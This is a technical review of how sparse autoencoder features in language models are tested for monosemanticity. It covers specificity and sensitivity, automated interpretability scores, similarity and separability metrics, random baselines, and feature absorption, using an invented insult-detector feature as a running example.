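Specificity is harder to measure when no formula can recognise the concept. Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate each firing from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the whole context) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the activating text). This works for concepts such as brain science, but the ratings depend on the judging model as well as on the feature. They had also selected the features they tested this way for having straightforward interpretations.

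### Sensitivity

The reverse measure, sensitivity, is the share of the concept's cases in which the feature fires. In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues show, the Arabic feature misses the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") five times, and another Arabic feature fires in exactly those places. The tokeniser splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second.

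To combine specificity and sensitivity in one number, Bricken and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between the feature's strength and the proxy. It is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relation. For the Arabic feature it is 0.74. If both signals were simply on or off, and rarely on, the correlation would be about

√(specificity × sensitivity)

With a specificity of 81%, a correlation of 0.74 would then mean a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the feature's strength varies.

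The correlation for the base64 feature is just 0.38, although its examples look highly specific. Bricken and colleagues attribute this mostly to the proxy. It treats base64 as a random string of letters, digits and two symbols, so it also flags hexadecimal strings, which use the digits and the letters A to F and have a separate feature in the dictionary. The base64 feature also does not fire on single digits, which one of the other two base64 features covers. A bad enough proxy could produce the low score by itself. If a feature fired on all base64 text and nothing else, but the proxy flagged seven tokens for every one that was really base64, the correlation would be √(1/7), or about 0.38.

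The feature for DNA sequences has a correlation of 0.8 with its proxy, and here too the proxy causes most of the disagreements. For example, the proxy rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space, while the feature correctly fires. A low correlation is therefore a reason to read the cases where the two disagree before deciding which is wrong.

On a larger model, the results were much worse. In a 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of the concepts that Templeton and colleagues had highlighted. The highlighted features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not fire at all in most of the passages rated at least 9 out of 10 for their concepts. The brain-science feature missed a text about why nerve fibres fail to regrow through scar tissue, and the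 tourist-attraction feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

Other features fired in some of the cases the main feature missed. One fired very close to the word "brain", often where the main feature did not. Another, for the history of tourist attractions, fired in all the top-rated passages on that subject. But Turner and colleagues could not find a set of interpretable features that accounted for every clear case of a concept.

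Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using their labels. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. In a million-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

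Some new texts written to imitate a feature's real examples failed to activate it, but poor imitation doesn't seem to be the reason. In a blinded check, human raters judged 79% of these texts to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves.

Most features did well on this test. This is consistent with the result for Claude because Tian and colleagues compared each feature with its own examples, while Turner and colleagues compared it with the concept in its label. A feature whose label is too broad can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, an informal study of Gemma 2 2B, describes a feature labeled as being about the historical and political context of Denmark that fires mostly on text about war, especially the German occupation.

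Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. (Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity.) They had to exclude 51% of features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the larger ones, because the features were rare or did not fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. The averages therefore cover only the more common and probably simpler features, but there is no sign that narrower features are more dependable.

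### Effects on the model's output

A feature could pass all of these tests and still reflect a pattern in the text that the model doesn't use. Looking at the model's output is a good check on this, because an SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them.

Bricken and colleagues calculated which tokens the Arabic feature makes more likely. Most effects were close to zero, but a small, separate group of tokens, all Arabic characters or parts of them, got a large boost. When they ablated the feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed strength while the model continued the list "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", and the model wrote text that matched the feature's label.

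The base64 feature had a less clear-cut effect because almost any short string of letters can occur in base64, and some of these strings have other uses. For example, "fr" is also an abbreviation for French, so it makes sense for the model to promote such tokens only weakly. Likewise, a good insult feature might promote "pig" and "snake" only slightly, because they are insults in some places and animals in others.

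These experiments can show that the model uses a feature, but they are weaker evidence that a particular label is correct. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give the example of a feature that detects the word "wait", which is common in written-out reasoning. Amplifying it could make a model write "wait" more often, and its answers might look more reflective, even if the feature doesn't represent reflection.

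Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more general weakness in causal tests. They replaced some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language its people speak. An SAE whose decoder directions had to stay near random starting points scored 0.73, about the same as an ordinary SAE, which scored 0.72.

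This result is less damaging than it seems, because the directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees and the encoder could learn freely. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The edits also change many features at once, so they test the dictionary more than any one feature. Still, a successful edit doesn't establish that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

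### The nearest neuron and the second model

To check whether the SAE had only rediscovered a neuron that was already easy to interpret, Bricken and colleagues looked for the neuron whose activity correlates best with the Arabic feature. That neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature's direction is also spread over many neurons, 27 of which have a weight of at least 0.1, so someone who looked only at individual neurons would have missed it.

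Comparing features with neurons tests whether the SAE was worth training. It doesn't establish whether a feature is monosemantic, because a feature that copied a monosemantic neuron would be just as monosemantic as the neuron.

Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of the features they sampled in Claude 3 Sonnet did not correlate above 0.3 with any neuron, and concluded that strong matches were rare. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that 0.3 is very high compared with chance, since correlations in a simulation with random numbers stayed below 0.02. Both points can be true. The features are related to individual neurons, as one would expect if features are built from neurons, but a neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of a feature's variance, so it is a poor substitute for the feature.

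The last of the original tests is to look for the same feature in another model. Bricken and colleagues trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, then trained a dictionary on it. The best match for the Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with the original. The correlation was 0.92 for the DNA and Hebrew features and 0.85 for the base64 feature.

Matches this close would be unlikely if the features were accidents of one training run. However, the two models were trained on the same text and the two SAEs were trained with the same loss, so both SAEs could easily have the same flaw. If the sparsity penalty favors a "red triangle" feature in one model, it will probably favor one in the other.

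### A model with random weights

Because the data are shared, the features might describe the text and not the model. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the numbers within each of the model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned but keeps the overall distribution of weights. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure in the activations than the text alone would.

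Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At the smaller sizes, random models had lower automated scores than trained ones, which agrees with the earlier result, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Even so, features in the random models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models fired on a wider range.

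So the single-token features found in the original control may be enough for a good score, because they are easy to describe and highly specific. A network can have them without learning anything, since even random weights give each token a distinctive activation. A feature that fires only on "idiot" is therefore no evidence that a model has learned about insults.

### Do ordinary features pass?

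The Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew features were easy cases. To see how interpretable the rest of the dictionary was, Adam Jermyn, one of Bricken's co-authors, rated a random sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored 412 activation intervals in all.

He formed an interpretation of each feature and neuron, then scored it on his confidence in it (up to 3 points), how well the activating tokens fitted it (5), how well the effects on output fitted it (3) and how specific it was (3). The median feature scored 12 out of 14, which meant a confident, specific and consistent interpretation, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant he couldn't even form a guess.

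The difference is so large that it would probably survive a stricter procedure, but the procedure had weaknesses. The only rater had helped write the paper. He judged how well examples fitted an interpretation he had formed from examples of the same feature, so he was not predicting anything new. The scale gives higher scores to narrow interpretations and no points for sensitivity, so W, the "idiot" detector, could score close to the maximum. The model also had only one layer, and abstract features in deeper models might score differently.

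A median also counts every feature equally. In an evaluation of hundreds of SAEs, Zhang and Wang found that the features that contribute most to total activation are systematically less interpretable than the others. An SAE could therefore have a high median even if its most active features were hard to interpret.

### What "this feature means insult" would require

The closest precedent for testing a label this abstract is Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning. They first found features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text, much as one might find insult features by comparing toxic comments with clean ones. They then tried to disprove the obvious interpretation, that these features represent reasoning.

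The first test was to insert into ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activated each candidate feature. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active, counting even small increases. A language model then examined 248 of the remaining candidates. It guessed what each one detected, wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate it, and paraphrased the reasoning that had activated it. None of the 248 passed, because each fired on some text without reasoning and failed to fire on some paraphrases.

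This second test is very strict, since the language model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind. It would help to know how many features for simpler concepts, such as Arabic script, would pass it. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning might be spread over many features, in which case no single feature could pass. The word-insertion test is harder to dismiss, and it should worry anyone looking for an insult feature, because insults also have a typical vocabulary.

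A feature that responds to words does not necessarily distinguish their meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) describes a feature in a GPT-2 SAE that responds with similar strength to 232 ambiguous words from unrelated domains, including "foot", "church" and "cell". The paper concludes that the feature tracks the form of words rather than a concept.

A feature that fires on "You are an idiot" could be detecting several things other than insults. Each alternative predicts different mistakes:

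| What the feature might detect | Other text it would fire on | Insult it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "idiot" | Dostoevsky wrote *The Idiot*. | You have the brains of a doorknob. |
| Hostility towards the reader | I will break your jaw. | My landlord is a moron. |
| Blunt remarks about the reader | You are late again. | His brother is a fool. |
| Toxicity in general | Someone should burn their house down. | None |

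An investigator would need many examples of each kind, labeled by several people, because people disagree about what counts as an insult. She should choose the feature using one set of texts and test it on another, since some features in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match the labels in any small set by chance.

She should also repeat the search in an SAE with random directions, because an insult feature's accuracy means little unless it beats that baseline. Korznikov and colleagues made this comparison for concepts such as sentiment and profession. In one case, the best single feature from an SAE with frozen random directions predicted the concept with 70% accuracy, the same as the best feature from an ordinary SAE.

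Specificity also depends on the proportion of insults in the test. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of insults and on 2% of everything else. Its specificity is 98% if half of the test comments are insults, but 31% if only 1% are, which may be closer to what a moderator sees on a polite forum. A fair report would give specificity and sensitivity at a realistic rate of insults and at several thresholds.

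Changing the feature should also affect the output in ways that fit the label. Ablating the insult feature should make insulting continuations less likely, while leaving threats and casual swearing mostly unchanged. Amplifying it should produce varied insults, not just "idiot" repeated. Finding a similar feature in a second model would add some support, especially if that model was trained on different data.

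If the feature passed every test except the one for sensitivity, it could still be monosemantic, but "insult" would be the wrong name for it. A narrower name, such as "remarks about the reader's intelligence", might be right, and the investigator would have to look elsewhere in the dictionary for features that respond to other insults.

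## Can monosemanticity be scored automatically?

Adam Jermyn's blind rating covered 162 features and neurons. An SAE for a modern language model can have more than a hundred thousand features, too many to check by hand, so researchers who compare SAEs need scores that a computer can calculate. Some of these scores depend on a language model that describes each feature in words. Others measure how similar a feature's inputs are, or how well the feature separates concepts that people have labeled.

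### Describing a feature and testing the description

In automated interpretation, a language model writes a description of a feature, and the description gets a score for how well it predicts when the feature fires. Korznikov and colleagues used a typical version:

1. Pick 200 features at random, leaving out any that almost never fire.
2. For each feature, collect up to 15 of the texts that activate it most strongly.
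3. Have GPT-4o-mini write a short description of what the texts share, such as "math expressions".
4. Assemble 100 test texts, 50 that activate the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
5. Give the description to a second copy of GPT-4o-mini, the judge, which guesses whether each text activates the feature.

The score is the share of correct guesses. In the notation of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), with M test texts, it is

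score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where yₘ is 1 if text m activates the feature and 0 otherwise, ŷₘ is the judge's guess, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. Random guessing would score 0.5.

This task is known as detection. In another version, fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the right tokens are marked. For a feature that fires on "idiot", the judge should accept "You are an «idiot»" and reject "You «are» an idiot". A judge can often pass detection by recognising the topic of a text, but fuzzing also requires it to identify the word the feature fires on. Heap and colleagues mostly used fuzzing because it takes little compute and its results correlate with those of an older method, simulation. In simulation, a language model predicts the feature's strength on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

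An early variation tested descriptions against a feature's effect on the output. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues gave the language model Claude a description of what activates a feature and asked whether the feature would make a particular token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were ones the feature strongly promotes, and the rest were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

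The choice of test texts strongly affects the score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found significantly lower scores when they tested descriptions only on random text, without the examples that activated the feature most strongly. SAE features still did better than the alternatives they tried, especially in early layers.

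A feature can also score low because its description is poor. One feature in Heap and colleagues' appendix has "lat" as the active token in all of its top examples, including "latimes" and the surname Dovlatov. The language model described it as "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". The feature is simple, but that description is too vague to predict when it activates.

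A description that is too broad is harder to catch. Suppose the language model describes feature W, which fires only on the word "idiot", as "insults". If the 50 texts that activate W are all insults, the judge gets all of them right. If 1% of random texts contain some other insult, the judge will get an average of half a text wrong among the 50 random texts. The expected score is 99.5%, even though W doesn't fire on any insult that uses a different word. Testing the description on insults without the word "idiot" would expose the mistake.

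### Similarity among the inputs

Other scores avoid these problems by leaving out the description. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose one for models that process images. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) is the average similarity between the images that activate a feature, with more weight on strong activations:

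MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images n and m. The feature's strength on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is aₙ, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate image model. (The paper describes the score as a weighted average, as here, but its printed formula divides by the number of pairs. That would push the score of any rarely active feature towards zero.)

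Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and computed the score on photographs from ImageNet. One feature with a score of 0.9 fires on close-up pictures of koalas. To compare the score with human judgment, they showed people the top images for two features and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. The majority agreed with the score 56% of the time when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and every time when they differed by more than 0.8.

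For one type of SAE on CLIP's last layer, the score changed with width as follows:

| Width, relative to the layer | Average MS | Best feature | Worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SAE (neurons) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ×1 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| ×4 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| ×16 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| ×64 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

The best feature's score improved as the dictionary grew, but the average peaked at four times the layer's size and then fell below its value for a dictionary the same size as the layer. The gap between the best and worst scores also grew, as would happen if features in wide dictionaries fire on very few images. A feature that fires on only two photographs scores about 1 if they are nearly identical and about 0 or less if they are unrelated.

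Even the SAE with the same width as the layer scored much higher than the neurons, so Pach and colleagues credit sparsity as well as width. However, the comparison puts neurons at a disadvantage, because a neuron is active to some degree on almost every image and its score is therefore close to the average similarity of two random photographs.

Sparser codes also scored higher. When only one feature could fire on each image, the average MS was 0.37, but the SAE explained 31% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active features, it explained 75% and the average MS fell to 0.07.

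MS also depends on which model is used to measure similarity. The figures above use an image model called DINOv2. With a version of CLIP instead, the neurons' average rises from 0.01 to 0.48, and the ×4 SAE's average rises from 0.23 to 0.62. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes this kind of difference to the geometry of the model's embeddings. In the version of CLIP tested in that paper, two images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3, so almost any set of images appears fairly coherent when measured with CLIP.

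They propose a score that needs no outside judge, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS). It represents each image by the set of SAE features that it activates above their average strength. If two images have the sets A and B, their similarity is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either:

|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A feature's TMS is the average of this ratio over pairs of images that activate it. A feature for bird wings should usually fire alongside features for beaks and feathers, so its images should share many active features, while an incoherent feature's images should share few.

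Filus and Pokuciński tested 54 SAEs on three image models. The correlation between TMS and MS across features ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 for SAEs trained on DINOv3 and from 0.22 to 0.90 for those trained on CLIP. They also removed the features most relevant to a category, such as a kind of animal, and measured how much worse a linear probe became at recognising that category. SAEs with a higher average TMS generally showed larger drops when only a few features were removed, which is some evidence that the score measures something useful.

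The sparsest TopK SAEs, with ten active features per image, had the highest TMS, partly because a sparser SAE has a higher minimum similarity between images that share a feature. If two images each activate K features and share only the one being scored, their similarity is 1/(2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 but 0.008 for K = 64.

TMS is also hard to compare across dictionary widths, because splitting one feature can change the score of another. Suppose we apply it to text, and a small dictionary gives "You are an idiot" and "You are a moron" the same two features, one for insults and one for remarks to the reader, so their similarity is 1. If a larger dictionary splits the insult feature into "idiot" and "moron", the sentences share only one feature out of three, and their similarity falls to 1/3. This lowers the TMS of the feature for remarks to the reader, although that feature hasn't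 changed.

### Separation of labeled concepts

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, start from texts that people have sorted into k concepts. (The paper later appeared at EACL 2026, a conference on language processing.) They estimate the distribution of a feature's strength for each concept, f₁ to fₖ, and mix these distributions equally to get M. The feature's score is the normalised Jensen-Shannon distance:

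D = √( [H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k )

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if a feature has the same distribution for every concept, because mixing identical distributions doesn't change the entropy, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. Unlike a count of how many concepts activate a feature, this score is higher when a feature fires weakly for one concept and strongly for another.

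The score for a whole layer or SAE is the average over its neurons or features. These are the results of Fereidouni and colleagues for the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| Labels | Neurons | 16,000 features, L0 of 116 | 65,000 features, L0 of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
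| Types of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The larger SAE scored higher on all five sets of labels, but it was also sparser, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of width.

Fereidouni and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts how selectively a concept can be removed. In two language models, higher separability was associated with a larger loss of accuracy on the target concept relative to other concepts. The correlation was 0.77 for methods that only partly suppress a feature. But the comparison pools neurons with SAE features, so a general difference between the two could explain much of the correlation.

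The choice of labels can determine the score, because fine labels will make any good broad feature look polysemantic. For example, a perfect toxicity feature that fires equally on insults, threats and identity attacks scores 1 if the labels are "toxic" and "clean". It scores 0 if the labels are "insult", "threat" and "identity attack", because it can't tell these apart.

### One spelling of one insult

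These scores can rank a nearly useless feature above a more useful one, as an invented example shows. A forum has 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 are insults. One feature fires only on "idi0t", a spelling people use to get past word filters, which appears in 100 of the insults. Another fires on 9,000 of the insults and 1,000 of the other comments. Each feature has an accurate description, which the judge applies without mistakes.

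| | "idi0t" feature | Insult feature |
|---|---|---|
| Insults it catches | 1% | 90% |
| Its firings that are insults | 100% | 90% |
| Detection score | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Jensen-Shannon score (insult or other) | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The insult feature loses points in detection because about five of the 50 texts that activate it are not insults, and about one in 90 of the texts that don't activate it is an insult. The "idi0t" feature gets a perfect score because its description matches its behavior exactly.

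The Jensen-Shannon result depends on a special rule by which Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all come from a single concept. Without this rule, if we treat features as on or off and apply the formula to all the comments, the "idi0t" feature scores only 0.07, because it is inactive on 99% of insults and so looks much the same for both groups. Wide dictionaries probably have more features this rare, so the rule may partly explain why their larger SAE scores higher.

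Similarity scores have the same bias. Suppose that a toxicity feature fires equally often on insults, threats and identity attacks. Two texts from the same group have a similarity of 0.6, and two from different groups have a similarity of 0.3. About a third of all pairs come from the same group, so the broad feature's average is

(1/3) × 0.6 + (2/3) × 0.3 = 0.4

Three narrower features, one for each group, would each score 0.6, up from 0.4 for the broad feature. The score would rise even if the broad feature was exactly what a moderator needed. A meaningless split, such as one into odd-numbered and even-numbered texts, would leave the score at 0.4, so the measure at least distinguishes sensible splits from arbitrary ones.

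Pach and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals with a method that makes the first few features give a rough reconstruction by themselves, which encourages them to be broad. The first three features had an average MS of 0.06. The average rose with each later group of features, reaching 0.24 in the last. Features in that last group also tended to cover narrower parts of the biological family tree.

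As wider dictionaries split concepts more finely, the best scores tend to rise, but the averages don't always. The average MS fell in the widest dictionaries, and Cunningham and colleagues found similar automated scores across dictionary sizes. In one of Heap and colleagues' experiments, a very small SAE reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the standard one but had similar automated scores. Features don't score lower for being narrow, but a wider dictionary can also add incoherent features, which lower the average.

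One remedy is to report how much of a concept a feature covers. The F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, is 0.02 for the "idi0t" feature and 0.90 for the insult feature. However, the score depends on which concept someone chooses beforehand, and the narrow feature would have a perfect F1 score if the concept were "the spelling idi0t". Reporting coverage would also reveal the gaps that absorption leaves in a broad feature, which the absorption rate measures separately.

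### Random models and random dictionaries

A useful score should be low when there is nothing to find, but SAEs for random models can get good automated scores, especially when the models are large. Heap and colleagues used several kinds of random model, including Pythia models before training and trained models whose weights they replaced with random numbers. As a control, they also fed trained models a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

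In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. A model with random weights can therefore score well, as long as each token still has a consistent vector.

Such scores can be accurate measures of monosemanticity, because a feature that fires on a single token responds to one thing. To tell these simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity is spread across tokens, again using entropy. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activity equally among eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In random models, features with higher entropy generally had worse scores. Only trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. A good insult feature should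 be one of these, since people insult each other in many ways, whereas the "idi0t" feature would have an entropy near zero.

Heap and colleagues also cite a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that results differ for language because many words are rare and already line up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare. They claim only that average scores can fail to reflect any extra structure SAEs find in trained language models, not that SAEs find none.

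Korznikov and colleagues randomised the dictionary instead of the model. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary SAE had an average detection score of 0.90, and their SAE with near-random decoder directions, described earlier, scored 0.88. They also trained an SAE whose encoder directions were random and fixed, so that it could learn only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of its features still scored above 0.7.

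As in the Paris and Tokyo test, the directions still had room to turn. At the limit, where its cosine similarity with the starting point is 0.8, a direction can be written as

0.8 × (random direction) + 0.6 × (any perpendicular direction)

so it could have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with an underlying feature. The typical similarity between two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the size of this model's activations, is only about 0.02. The SAE with the fixed encoder is a stricter test, and there the scores did fall.

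Neither comparison shows whether the ordinary SAE found the model's underlying features, because nobody knows what they are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known features, each a direction in 100-dimensional space. In the simplest case, where all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of the three came close to only three features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

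Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend running the random baselines alongside every new design. By that standard, results for their ordinary SAE would include both its score of 0.90 and its 0.02 lead over the baseline.

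## Does the broad feature survive once narrower ones appear?

When a larger dictionary adds narrower features, a broad feature sometimes survives and looks the same as before, but no longer fires on some of its cases because a narrower feature fires there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how a feature for numerical quantities may stop firing on dates and percentages once the dictionary has separate features for those. The feature's top examples would still all be numbers, so nobody reading them would notice the gap.

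Finding such gaps requires a concept with clear-cut cases, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples ("tartan has the first letter: T") and had it name the first letter of a new word, which it does well. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the activations at the new word. They then compared the probes with features from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model. No SAE's first-letter features matched the probes' average F1 score.

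### A split that does no harm

In one Gemma Scope SAE, two features align with the probe for the letter L. One fires on tokens that start with lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with capital "L". This is ordinary splitting, and Chanin and colleagues don't consider it a problem. Both features are easy to find and name, and an analyst who wants "starts with L" can combine them.

Chanin and colleagues detect such splits with k-sparse probing, which tests how well a concept can be predicted from only k features. They train a probe on all the features with a penalty that favors small weights, then keep the k features with the largest weights and train an ordinary probe on those. For L, going from one feature to two raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01. For N, which had not split, each extra feature added less than 0.01. They count a split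 when an added feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, and say that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

This test only finds large pieces. Suppose a feature never fires wrongly but misses a fraction x of the concept, and a second feature covers exactly what it misses. Adding the second feature raises F1 by

x / (2 − x)

which exceeds 0.03 only if x is more than about 6%. A feature that takes over a single word from "starts with S" would go unnoticed.

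### The silence on "short"

In another Gemma Scope SAE, at layer 3, feature 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

So far, this could just be an imperfect detector next to an unrelated feature for a word. To find out which feature carries the information about the letter, Chanin and colleagues made three checks:

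1. They compared the decoder direction of feature 1085 with the S probe. The cosine similarity was 0.12, only about a fifth of the main feature's. But feature 1085 also fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.
2. They ablated each feature in turn at the token "short" and measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6. As Shi and colleagues note, no other feature had an effect as large as 0.5.
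3. They removed the part of feature 1085 that lies along the S probe and then ablated what was left. The large effect disappeared.

Ablating the "short" feature might have hurt spelling because it removed information about the word's identity. If so, ablating everything in the feature except the S direction should still have hurt spelling. In the last check it didn't, so the effect came from the S direction. The dictionary still contains the information that "short" starts with S, but in a feature that anyone would label "the word short".

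### Why training favors the gap

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy model with four underlying features in perpendicular directions. One was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with four features recovered them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features (the child) appear only when the common one (the parent) did, still in 5% of inputs. The SAE's feature for the parent switched off whenever the child was present, and the decoder direction of its feature for the child became the sum of the parent and child directions. The other two features were unaffected.

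Call the parent toxicity and the child insult. Then 20% of inputs are toxic without an insult, 5% are toxic insults and 75% are neither. As in the example of the red triangle, one feature for the combination is cheaper than two separate ones:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic without an insult (20%) | toxicity at 1 | toxicity at 1 |
| Toxic insult (5%) | toxicity at 1, insult at 1 | combined feature at 1.41 |
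| Expected L0 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Expected L1 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 1.41 × 0.05 ≈ 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

(The L1 figures assume decoder directions of length one. The proof in *A is for Absorption* lets the combined direction be longer, which lowers the second figure to 0.25.)

The encoder can produce the gap by subtraction. If t and i are the strengths of toxicity and insult in the activation, the toxicity feature's score becomes t − i, which is 1 for a toxic comment without an insult and 0 for a toxic insult. The encoder can also subtract only a fraction δ of the insult strength, in which case the toxicity feature fires at 1 − δ on insults and the combined feature supplies the rest. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction stays perfect for every δ from 0 to 1 while the sparsity penalty falls steadily, so each small step towards absorption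 lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares solutions only within this family, so it doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs.

Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. It also appeared in a toy BatchTopK SAE, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of inputs. Absorbing the parent feature lets another feature be active in its place, which improves the reconstruction.

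When the strengths vary, the gap may be only partial. A combined feature adds toxicity and insult in a fixed ratio, so the toxicity feature has to make up any shortfall in toxicity. In a version of the toy model where the parent's strength varied, the parent's feature fired at 0.22 instead of 1.00 when both were present at full strength, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. A word that is usually but not always toxic can also weaken a toxicity feature. In another version of the model, where the child appeared without the parent in 5% of its cases, the parent's feature fired at 0.67 when both were present.

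### How often does it happen?

To count cases in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first find the main feature for a letter, or several if k-sparse probing shows a split. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are silent, taking a random 200 if there are more. For each token, they estimate how much ablating each active feature would affect the model's spelling. The token counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one. Then

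absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens with that letter that the probe gets right

If the probe finds 1,000 tokens that start with S, for example, and 100 of them meet the test, the rate is 10%.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small language models. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates for the Gemma Scope SAEs at about 0.35. The rate rose with width and sparsity, as expected from the toy model. A wider dictionary has room for more of the narrow features that can take over cases, and a lower L0 adds pressure against firing a parent alongside its child.

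Shi and colleagues review SAEBench, a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 features increased absorption in every design except the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an absorption rate of 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40, compared with 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs.

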